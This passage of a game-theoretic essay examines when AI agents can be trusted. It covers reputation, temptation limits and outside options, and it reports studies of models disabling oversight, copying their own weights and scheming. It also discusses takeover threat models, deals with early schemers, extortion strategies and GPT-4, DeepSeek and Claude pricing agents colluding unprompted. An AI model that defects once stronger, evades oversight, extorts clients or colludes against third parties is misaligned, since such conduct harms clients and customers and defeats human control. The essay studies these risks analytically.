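We can fit the hiring game to this model. The usual agent earns 3 from honest work and 5 from cheating. Suppose clients think it might instead be a less tempted agent that earns 4 from honest work and 5 from cheating. If the usual agent could commit to any rule, it would be honest on a random third of its jobs. Clients would be just willing to hire it, and it would average 4.33. But it can't commit, and if clients knew how tempted it was, a patient agent could average at most 3. Clients' uncertainty about which agent they face lets it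 average up to about 3.73, by Pei's formula.

The agent can't earn that much by always being honest. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, clients trust the agent at first and slowly learn about it. During this phase, the less tempted type mixes honest work with cheating. The more tempted type cheats whenever its reputation is very good and sometimes works honestly when it isn't, to rebuild it. If the more tempted type is patient, it ends up being honest on at most about a third of the jobs clients give it.

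These are the best equilibria for the agent, and there are others in which nobody trusts it. But the best ones show that a client shouldn't assume an agent has reformed because it does a run of honest jobs after cheating. The agent may be rebuilding its reputation so that it can cheat again.

### What honest work says about disposition

In the 100-job game, a commitment type and a strategic type produce identical records for the first 95 jobs. After 95 honest jobs, the client should therefore still think there is only a 1% chance that the agent is a commitment type. The client can count on honest work in the 95th job when five more are still to come. If the dealings unexpectedly ended with that job, and the agent knew, the chance of honest work would be 1%.

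If an agent built a good record while honesty was in its interest, that record is good evidence of how it will act while this remains true, but poor evidence of how it will act otherwise. In the experiments with o3, a client who had seen the late version only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty would have badly misjudged how often it would break its promise once it believed otherwise.

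One reply is that a long record covers many different temptations, and a strategic agent would surely have given in to some of them. This is a good reply when it is true. Suppose a strategic agent would have cheated on 10% of the occasions in the record, independently each time, and the client would have noticed. A commitment type is certain to do each job honestly and a strategic agent is 90% likely to, so n honest jobs multiply the odds in favour of the commitment type by 1/0.9ⁿ. The first column of results below shows how this changes an initial belief of 1% that the agent is a commitment type.

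| Honest jobs on the record | Every cheat noticed | Half of cheats noticed | One strategic agent in ten always cheats, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 66% | 12% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 63% | 1.1% |

A record of a hundred honest jobs is close to proof if the assumptions hold. If the client would have noticed only half of any cheating, the same record is much weaker evidence, because some of the jobs that look honest may not have been.

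In the last column, strategic agents still cheat 10% of the time on average, but their choices are no longer independent from job to job. Nine out of ten are patient enough never to cheat on jobs like these, and the other one would cheat every time. The first honest job rules out the one that always cheats. The remaining strategic agents behave just like commitment types, so further jobs can't help tell them apart. A good record therefore needs jobs that would have tempted different kinds of strategic agent, not just many jobs or jobs that look different from each other.

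A client learns the most from jobs where a strategic agent would probably have cheated. For example, the agent may have believed that a job was its last for that client, or that nobody would ever check it, when the client could in fact check it later. If a strategic agent would cheat on 90% of such jobs, two honest ones raise the client's belief that the agent is honest from 1% to 50%. The same increase would take 44 ordinary jobs. But if the agent realises that the client has staged the situation, it has its usual reason to be honest, and its honesty on that job proves nothing.

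Even the 99.7% depends on there being only two types of agent. At δ = 0.9, an agent that loses a client loses 18 in future payoffs, so a strategic agent that expects the client to catch any cheating is honest whenever cheating would gain it less than 18. Such an agent would keep a perfect record over a hundred jobs where it could gain between 1 and 17 by cheating, even though it would cheat for 20. The client should therefore record the largest gain the agent has turned down, and whether the agent thought it could get away with taking it.

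## Check the largest temptation and the agent's power to do without us

A record shows which temptations an agent has turned down so far. The client also needs to know how large a temptation the agent could meet later, and whether the agent would still be worse off without the client by then. An agent that works honestly for 3 a round may defect if one job lets it take 500, or if it learns to earn 3 a round on its own.

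### The largest gain that future business can outweigh

For an agent that earns R from honest work and P when nobody hires it, the cost today of losing the client is

δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P).

The limit is the largest one-time gain the agent has reason to turn down. In the hiring game, it is 18 at δ = 0.9 (9 times the usual gain of 2) and 198 at δ = 0.99 (99 times). If the client catches only half of all cheats, the limit halves.

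| Discount factor (δ) | Limit if the client catches every cheat | Limit if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 99 |

The price of a job is a poor guide to how much an agent could gain by defecting. Suppose a client pays the agent 3 to test its payment software and gives it the password to an account that holds 500. The agent needs a δ of at least 0.996 to leave the money alone, even if the client is certain to find out. The client can't do much about the agent's patience, but it can connect the software to a test account with no real money in it. The client should therefore list everything the agent could take, sell or damage with its access, as well as the ways it could do the job badly.

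### When the stakes peak

In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), Rotemberg and Saloner studied a cartel whose customers buy more in some periods than in others. Every firm sees how strong demand is before setting its price. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, so it gains the most in a boom. Its future loss is the same in a boom as in a normal period, because current demand in the model doesn't affect later demand.

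Suppose two firms evenly split a profit of 100 in a normal period and 300 in a boom, and booms occur half the time. A firm that undercuts the other gains an extra 50 in a normal period or 150 in a boom. Competition then wipes out all later profit, which costs the firm an average of 100 a period. At δ = 0.55, that loss is worth about 122 today, enough to deter cheating in normal periods but not in booms. Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel survives by charging less when demand is high, which in this example means holding the firms' combined boom profit to about 157.

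A client can cut down an unusually large job in the same way. Suppose one job in 100 is 20 times the usual size, and the agent's gains from honest work and from cheating grow in proportion. Cheating on the large job gains the agent 40. At δ = 0.9, its future business, including later large jobs, is worth only about 21, so it cheats. If the client gives it just under half of the large job and the rest to someone else, the agent would do its share honestly. If one large job makes others more likely, the agent has more to lose by cheating, and the client can safely give it a bigger share.

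The client may not know which jobs are tempting. Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, study agents who see the size of each temptation, but clients never do. An agent's record shows only its number of known betrayals, or black marks. All the agents have the same character, so their behavior differs only because their temptations and records differ. An agent betrays a client whenever the temptation is larger than what it would lose from another black mark.

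Suppose honest work earns the agent 1, and cheating earns it an extra amount, the temptation, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. There is a 90% chance of another round, and clients refuse any agent with two black marks. By the formula in Aperjis and colleagues, an agent with a clean record cheats when the temptation is above about 6.2, which happens 38% of the time. An agent with one mark cheats only when it is above about 9.3, or 7% of the time. The agent with the worse record is more trustworthy here because one more mark would lose it all future work. Clients that overlook a first offence should expect the agent to save that offence for a large temptation.

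### Sellers who take the money and leave

A record that counts betrayals without showing their size is easy to exploit. Aperjis and colleagues note that eBay's summary score showed buyers how many negative ratings a seller had, but not the prices of the items involved. A seller could be honest about a hundred cheap items and lie about one very expensive one. Buyers could look up a sale's price for 90 days afterward, so a careful cheat would take a break after a large fraud.

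Some cheats don't plan to come back. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, a dark-web marketplace that had opened in January 2014, shut it down and disappeared with their customers' bitcoins. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in *Dark Web's 'Evolution Market' Vanishes* (2015) that some of its merchants put the loss at more than $12 million. The site held buyers' payments until their goods arrived, so the amount its operators could steal grew as more people trusted it.

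If the operators thought they had a 90% chance of staying in business from one month to the next, then under the formula their future income was worth nine times a month's income. By this rough estimate, they would have had to earn more than about $1.3 million a month to prefer that income to $12 million at once. An AI agent that handles payments for a growing number of clients could face a similar choice, even if nobody offers it a larger job.

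### Starting small

One precaution is to start the agent on small jobs and give it larger ones as it proves honest. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) analyses this approach for two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. If both are willing to cooperate, they can get started however pessimistic they are at first, as long as the initial stakes are low enough.

How fast the jobs grow affects when an impatient agent cheats. Take an agent with δ = 0.4, too impatient to be honest on jobs of a constant size. It can cheat today, or do one honest job and cheat on the next, larger one. Waiting is better if δ times the growth factor is more than 1/2. If each job is 10% larger than the last, the agent cheats on the first one, when the client has little to lose. If each is 50% larger, it works honestly until the jobs stop growing and then cheats on a big one. To expose this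 agent early, the client has to keep growth below 25% a round.

Increasing the size of jobs slowly won't expose a patient agent, which can do every small job honestly and still cheat on a large enough one. Starting small limits what the client loses to impatient agents, but the client still needs to cap the largest temptation.

### When the agent can do without the client

So far we have assumed that the agent receives a payoff of 1 per round when nobody hires it. This payoff is its outside option, P, and raising it weakens the threat of refusing to hire the agent. With R = 3 and a cheating payoff of 5, honesty is worthwhile only if δ ≥ 2/(5 − P).

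| Payoff when nobody hires the agent (P) | Lowest δ at which honesty pays | Largest one-time gain outweighed at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| 3 | none | 0 |

At P = 3, the agent earns as much alone as from honest work, so no amount of patience gives it a reason to be honest. Above 3, it would prefer not to do the honest work.

P is what the agent would earn without the job. It might come from other clients who haven't heard about the cheating, or from running its own business on rented computers. Savings don't raise P by themselves, because the agent keeps them whether it cheats or not. A client that looks only at the agent's current income can misjudge P, since the agent may be able to earn money in ways it has had no reason to try.

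An outside option can also improve over time. If both sides know when P will reach 3, cooperation can unravel well before that date, just as it can before a known last round. If the date is uncertain, the chance that P reaches 3 in the next round counts as a chance that the dealings end. A 5% chance per round lowers an effective discount factor of 0.9 to about 0.86, which reduces the largest gain the agent would turn down from 18 to about 12.

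The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme case, which he called a treacherous turn, in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its own goals once it is too strong for humans to stop. Its values don't have to change. An agent in the hiring game whose P rises unexpectedly from 1 to 3 behaves the same way, and its honest record from when it was weak is little evidence of what it will do once it is strong.

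Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Some tried to disable their oversight or copied what they believed were their own weights to another server. The researchers staged these situations, and copying a file doesn't show that a model could support itself, so the experiments are better evidence of what models might attempt than of how good their outside options are.

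### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein ask what could keep humans and AI systems from trying to disable each other when their goals conflict. They treat humanity as one player and AI as the other. An attack by humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. An attack by AI includes anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

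| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Repeating the game, the usual remedy, isn't available here because a side that has lost can't retaliate in the next round. A contract not to attack doesn't help either, since a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it and nobody to sue.

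They also consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. Suppose this right raises an AI's payoff from obeying human demands from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from exploiting it from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to war, which is worth 1,000 to it, and humans prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which is worth 3,000 to them, so neither side attacks. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement would fail, because no division of 3,999 gives the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since it costs them money.

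Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could sell a vaccine design for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal because it is small. Each honest trade earns each side 3, and if both prefer trading to attacking, they can trade again the next day. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

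### What future trade has to be worth

The figure of 1,667 trades ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades, but no number of trades is enough if δ is below 0.9994. Below that threshold, even an endless stream of 3s is worth less than 5,000 today, and at δ = 0.99 it is worth only 300. To reach the threshold with one trade a week, the two sides would have to value next year at about 97% of this year, after allowing for the chance that the dealings end. With one trade a day, they would have to value it at about 80%.

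Larger trades also lower the δ required. If each trade earned both sides 300, a δ of 0.94 would be enough. Salib and Goldstein intend their numbers only as illustrations, so the useful test is whether the value of all future trade is greater than the value of an attack.

The way the model counts past trade also makes peace look easier. An attacker's total payoff is 5,000 whatever it earned before, so an AI that attacks after 1,667 trades loses the gains from all of them. A real AI would more likely keep the computing power it had already bought. In that case only future trade can deter it, and that trade has to be worth more than 5,000 at every point.

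The appendix to their article shows how much this matters, using a three-round game in which cooperation earns each side 4 a round and a one-sided attack gives the attacker a total of 10. Three rounds of cooperation earn 12, so both sides cooperate to the end. If an attacker could instead add 10 to its earlier gains, it would earn 18 by attacking in the last round. Both sides would then attack in the last round and, by backward induction, in the first round too.

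Even when future trade is valuable enough, peace isn't guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein call this game a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will cooperate and to attack if the other will attack. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side and the attack payoffs are as before, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. They argue that granting AI systems legal rights early, while humans could still force them to work, would be a believable sign that humans intend to trade, because humans would be giving up the option of forcing them.

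### When the balance of power shifts

Salib and Goldstein don't claim that trade restrains every AI. They sort AI systems by power:

- Humans can reliably control a low-power system, so rights make little difference to the danger.
- A moderate-power system has roughly human-level abilities, within wide limits. It has some chance of escaping human control, but fighting humans is risky for it.
- A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. If it also has nothing to gain from trade, the article concludes that humans are "dead either way".

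The proposal is for moderate-power systems, but these may become high-power ones, perhaps using resources they earned through trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could then delay a conflict and make it worse for humans.

If humans expect this, they also have a reason to attack early. International relations scholars call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids the trap because it makes both sides better off. By the arithmetic above, trade avoids it only if enough future trade remains. If humans expected an AI to overpower them after another 1,000 trades on average, peace would be worth about 3,000 to them, less than the 5,000 they would get from a successful attack now.

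They propose slowing the shift. The law could require an AI to get human approval before it improves its own abilities, to report how it uses its computing power, and to stay out of weapons and political influence. Fines and bans can deter an AI that has property and customers to lose, unlike a system that already expects to be deleted. The penalty should reflect how much the violation helped the AI gain power, which may be much more than the harm done so far.

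Humans could also keep an attack risky or damaging for an AI. An off switch that works only some of the time still makes attacking riskier. A system that destroyed the factories for advanced AI chips in an emergency would harm an AI a lot and might harm humans much less. The losses from fighting leave room for a settlement. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%.

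These measures must keep up with the AI's abilities, and the AI must not be able to evade them. A duty to report is also weaker if the AI can hide what it does.

### The case that a superintelligence won't keep its word

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a much worse outcome. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider an AI that humans could still shut down. The AI promises humans a large share of the universe's resources if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans should refuse, because the AI would have no reason to keep the promise once humans couldn't punish it.

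People sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is an accident of evolution. A good reputation pays off far in the future, and natural selection couldn't easily produce people who cheat only when their reputation isn't at stake, so it produced a general dislike of cheating instead. They doubt that AI training will do the same. Even if a young AI sincerely intended to keep its promise, the superintelligence it became might feel no more bound by it than an adult feels by a promise made at age four.

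Repeated dealings don't solve this, in their view, because the end of the game is sometimes obvious. European powers made treaties with Native American peoples and broke some of them once those peoples could no longer resist. This may have hurt the Europeans' reputation with others, but evidently not enough to stop them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humans can't tell a promise that will last from one that won't. They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one nothing. The purchase makes sense only if the car is at least 80% likely to work. A dealer who notices that the buyer can't tell the difference will bring out the broken cars. The car is no more likely to work because the buyer badly wants one or because the dealer makes more promises.

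Very capable AI systems might be able to make binding deals with each other. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots cooperate even if their code is different. But humans can't read an AI's mind well enough to make such deals with it, let alone predict the decisions of the superintelligence it might become.

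### Does comparative advantage answer them?

Salib and Goldstein can reply that their plan depends on each new trade being worth more than attacking, not on a superintelligence honouring an old promise. They argue that trading could remain the better option long after AI systems are better than humans at everything.

Their argument uses comparative advantage, the idea that a party should do the work for which it gives up the least. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI whose goal was to find prime numbers might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power on mathematics. The better the AI became at mathematics, the more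 it would lose by doing other work.

An AI can gain by hiring humans only if they don't use up whatever it is short of. Humans don't need advanced AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. But they do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and let humans starve.

Their example also compares hiring Betty only with not hiring her. It leaves out taking Betty's office and renting it out, which Alice can't do. Suppose an AI gets 3 a round from trading with humans, 2 from ignoring them and 4 from using their land, energy and factories for itself. Comparative advantage explains why trading is better than ignoring humans, but the AI's outside option is 4, so it would attack if it could do so safely and with few resources.

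Salib and Goldstein's best answer is that war destroys resources and a moderate-power AI might lose. This is a good reason to expect trade to help while humans can still do serious damage. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with what happens afterwards, when an AI would lose and risk almost nothing by attacking. Comparative advantage alone doesn't protect anyone at that point.

Although the two sides reach different conclusions, both expect bargaining to fail against an AI that has no reason to fear humans and nothing to gain from them. They disagree about how soon an AI could reach that point and whether humans can delay it. A long moderate stage makes future trade valuable, but a short one may give an AI a reason to cooperate only until it ends.

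### Deals with AI systems that are still weak

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI systems may keep deals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes making deals with such systems. A schemer is an AI that hides goals that conflict with ours and works strategically towards them. An early schemer has little chance of gaining lasting control, and Redwood Research takes "little" to mean about 1% or less.

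Such an AI has a poor outside option. Its developer will soon replace it with a more capable model, which may have quite different goals. The AI could secretly help the new model take over, but the new model may never repay it. The two can't agree on terms beforehand because the new model doesn't exist yet, whereas the AI can already negotiate with humans.

Under the proposed deal, the AI might reveal its real goals, stop sabotaging safety research or point out security flaws. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation, whose trustees would use it to further the AI's interests in ways that don't harm anyone. Most of the money might stay invested until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its side.

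Suppose an AI values control of the future at 1,000 and has a 1% chance of getting it if it refuses a deal with humans. Refusing is then worth 10, so the AI does better by accepting an offer worth 50 if it thinks humans are more than 20% likely to keep their word. If its chance of control were 20%, refusing would be worth 200, and it would reject any offer worth less than that even if it trusted humans completely. An AI would therefore accept a smaller offer before it becomes powerful, provided it wants something that humans are able and willing to give.

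The AI must also be able to keep the deal. It may agree in one conversation and have no memory of the deal in the next. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement, or adding a summary to its later instructions. Some promises, such as not attempting a takeover, are hard to check at the time. It is easier to trade for something that humans can test immediately, such as a security flaw or a demonstration that the model can hide its reasoning.

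### Why an AI may doubt our promises

Redwood Research considers human credibility the main obstacle to deals with AIs. Once an AI has revealed that its goals conflict with its developer's, the developer can retrain it without paying what it promised. This puts the developer in the position of the agent in the hiring game. If keeping its word is worth 2 to the developer in each future deal and δ is 0.9, it has reason to pay debts of up to 18. This also requires that the models it deals with next learn whether it kept its word. Promises of large payments that the developer can put off for years are therefore the least believable.

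An AI has further reasons for doubt that a human business partner wouldn't. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that developers choose what a model learns and routinely test it in invented situations. The model often can't tell its developer from a customer pretending to be the developer. No law prevents people from defrauding it. A generous offer might be another test, and a model that responded by admitting to bad goals could lose what it cares about and get nothing in return.

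Testing can't simply stop, because developers need to know how a model behaves when it thinks it could do harm. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden suggests three ways to keep some promises believable:

1. Developers would not deceive models about deals. They could still invent other situations, but not fake offers to pay a model for evidence about its goals.
2. Developers would choose a particular string of text and never lie to a model when that string was present. They would also remove it from messages sent by customers.
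3. Developers would compensate models that had harmed their own interests by helping humans, especially if the model had acted on false information.

The third idea is meant to make honesty worthwhile even for a model that suspects a trick. If the model helps and the offer turns out to have been fake, the developer should still make up for the loss later. This would require developers to keep the model's weights and preferably a record of what it saw when it decided. The model would also have to believe that somebody will eventually check.

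Forethought turns these ideas into a draft policy for an imaginary company. Only a few authorised employees could use the special text, which marks the beginning and end of a statement that the model can trust. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would publish a report each quarter. The policy allows for false statements between the marks in two cases. They might appear in the text that a model first learns from, since that text includes public discussion of the policy. The company might also use them to test a model that it had taught not to trust marked statements.

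A model could still wonder whether the policy itself was fake. Forethought hopes that years of public discussion would be hard to forge, and that models could learn about the policy from their training data. This is a reason to adopt such a policy early, before much depends on it. Under the policy, researchers would have to give up some useful experiments, such as falsely offering a model money to confess to see what it does.

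Small broken promises could weaken this evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares report that in mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000. Some users treated this as an ordinary trick and never meant to pay. Although they expect a superintelligence to break its promises to humans, Yudkowsky and Soares think humans should not make such offers unless they intend to honor them.

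## Check what else repeated dealings can sustain

The two construction firms cooperate by bidding high, so the city overpays. The firms' payoff table leaves out the city's losses, so those losses don't affect which arrangements the firms can sustain. The same conditions that help sustain honest dealing, which are patience, a long horizon and bids that both firms can see, also help the firms keep overcharging the city.

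### What patient players can end up with

The dotted area shows the average payoffs that the folk theorem allows for two firms. It covers every mix of the four single-round outcomes that gives each firm more than 1 a round on average. Each firm can guarantee itself 1 a round by bidding low, so no equilibrium gives it less.

```
rival's average payoff
5 |
  |
4 |    ...
  |    .......
3 |    ..........E
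  |    ............
2 |    ..............
  |    ...............L
1 |    D................
  |
0 |____|____|____|____|____|
  0    1    2    3    4    5   firm's average payoff
```

At D both firms always bid low, and at E both always bid high. At L both firms bid high in odd rounds, and in even rounds the first firm undercuts the second, which bids high anyway. This lopsided split gives the first firm an average of 4 and the second 1.5. If either firm breaks the pattern, both bid low forever, so the second firm accepts 1.5 because it would otherwise be left with 1. The same kind of calculation as for grim trigger shows that this is an equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.84.

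The hiring game has lopsided equilibria too. Suppose the agent openly fakes every second job, and the client hires it every time because the agent would fake every job after a single refusal. The agent again averages 4 and the client 1.5. The client needs a δ of at least 1/2 and the agent only 0.37, so an agent too impatient to be honest on every job could still sustain this pattern. The client is worse off here for being patient, because a client that cared only about the current job would never accept a faked one.

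### Extortion

A lopsided pattern lasts only if both players expect it. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can also impose an unfair split alone. They used the construction firms' payoffs and a game so long that only average scores matter.

Call the amount by which a player's average exceeds 1 its surplus. An extortioner picks a factor, such as 3, and plays so that its surplus is three times its rival's, whatever the rival does. It needs to remember only the last round:

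| Last round | Extortioner's payoff minus 1 | Rival's payoff minus 1 | First minus 3 × second | Chance that the extortioner now bids high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid high | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Rival undercut the extortioner | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Extortioner undercut the rival | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both bid low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the fourth column divided by 26, plus 1 if the extortioner has just bid high. After both bid high, for example, it is 1 − 4/26, or 11/13.

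*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that this rule fixes the ratio. The fourth column divided by 26 equals, on average, the change in the extortioner's chance of bidding high from one round to the next. Because a probability stays between 0 and 1, these changes can't add up to more than 1 in either direction, however long the game lasts. The average of the fourth column therefore approaches zero, which makes the extortioner's surplus three times the rival's.

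If the rival always bids high, the extortioner bids high in 7 of every 11 rounds on average and undercuts it in the other 4. The extortioner then averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the rival 21/11, or about 1.91. If the rival always bids low, both end up with 1. The rival therefore does best by bidding high every time, although this leaves it far behind the extortioner, and a longer memory doesn't help it.

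Each increase in the extortion factor adds less to the extortioner's best score, which approaches 4.33 at the right-hand corner of the dotted area. Meanwhile, the rival's score falls to 1, which removes the rival's reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson also simulated a rival that kept making small changes to raise its own score. With a factor of 5, the rival learned to cooperate fully in all ten runs they show, but it scored only about 1.59 while its opponent scored about 3.94. Someone could exploit an AI agent this way if it learns only from its own score.

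A rival that understands it is being extorted can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both players, and hope for better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. They add that refusing is useless if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

### When extortion stops paying

Two extortioners do badly against each other because each would need a surplus three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. As extortion spreads through a population, extortioners meet each other more often and lose their advantage. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, evolution favoured extortion only in populations of about ten players or fewer. In larger populations, extortioners helped to break up groups of constant defectors, and more cooperative strategies then took over.

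In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012), Adami and Hintze consider extortioners that recognise and spare each other. They argue that the advantage of recognising each other would be short-lived, because opponents would evolve to counteract it.

Extortion did better in the simulations when the players came from two separate populations and one adapted more slowly. In one case, the slower side got more than 90% of the surplus because the faster side kept adjusting to its demands. An AI agent whose developer rarely updates it might gain a similar advantage over clients that constantly adjust to it.

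People often refuse unfair terms. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each without telling them that their partner was a computer program. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning they were designed to encourage cooperation but not to outscore the student. The students cooperated 34% of the time with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones. The extortionate programs outscored the students they played, but the generous programs scored over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

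This result depends on what people know about their partner. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether students knew they were facing a computer. Against students who knew and played 500 rounds, extortion averaged 2.94 a round and generosity 2.26. Extortion had no such advantage in shorter games, or when students didn't know about the computer. The researchers suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need time to learn what pays. Both tendencies would help an AI agent that tried to extort its clients.

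D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try extortion themselves. These attempts succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

### Agents that cooperate against a third party

The victim of extortion is a player and can refuse to cooperate. In collusion, the players treat each other well but harm someone outside the game, who does not have that option.

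Suppose the client in the hiring game employs a second agent to check the first one's work. The worker fakes a job, which gains it 2, and gives the checker 1 of that for approving the job. No court would enforce this deal, but repeated dealings can sustain it, because the worker loses the approvals if it stops paying, and the checker loses the payments if it reports the worker.

At δ = 0.9, the checker's future payments are worth 9, so the client would have to offer a reward of more than 9 for reporting a fake. The client could instead pick one of ten checkers at random for each job. Each checker would then see this worker in only a tenth of later rounds, so its future payments would be worth 0.9. A reward of 1 would be enough, provided the other checkers don't join the scheme.

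Economists have mostly studied collusion between sellers, which they call tacit when the sellers keep prices high without an agreement. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple learning programs can collude this way. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes the programs, which used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. With no instruction to collude, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, meaning the price in a single-round equilibrium. They punished a price cut by lowering their own prices, and the punishment faded over several periods.

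Some economists doubted that this would matter in practice, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them. Others argued that programs could produce similar results without any real threat of punishment, because they stop experimenting too soon.

Language models don't need this extra training. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers over 300 periods. Each copy saw the prices from the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next decision. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

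The researchers ran this 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices rose above the competitive level with both. One prompt mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The other repeated the importance of profit and led to higher prices than the first, with total profits close to what a monopolist would earn. A seller could therefore write an innocent prompt and still get an agent that colludes. In a 2026 revision, the researchers report that the results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

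To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. Fear of retaliation therefore explains part of the result, though actual retaliation was mild. With the prompt that led to higher prices, an agent cut its price by about 0.10 for each unit its rival had cut in the previous period.

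### Which sellers collude

The conditions that help an agent stay honest also help sellers collude, so removing them should lower prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using sellers based on the DeepSeek-R1 model. They set each seller's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
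|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Two patient, one a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Theory predicts that more sellers make collusion harder. If N sellers share the profit equally and a seller that undercuts the others takes all of it for one round, the threshold formula gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/N. The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers and 4/5 for five. The experiment fits this prediction from three sellers up, but three sellers priced further above the competitive level than two did, possibly because the competitive price falls when a third seller enters.

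In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied markets where sellers use models from different companies. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. Each model was its company's cheapest, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the last column, 0% means the sellers earned only the competitive profit and 100% means they earned the monopoly profit.

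| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

These sellers had the same market and the same instructions but settled at very different prices. Even among DeepSeek's runs, half settled near the competitive price and half between 1.6 and 2.2. By the grim trigger formula, a δ of about 0.56 is enough to sustain the monopoly price in this market, so patient sellers could settle at either the competitive price or the monopoly price.

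GPT's prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt the sellers as well, so its negative figure isn't a sign of competition. In four of the Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00, where every Gemini seller had opened, and the sellers earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

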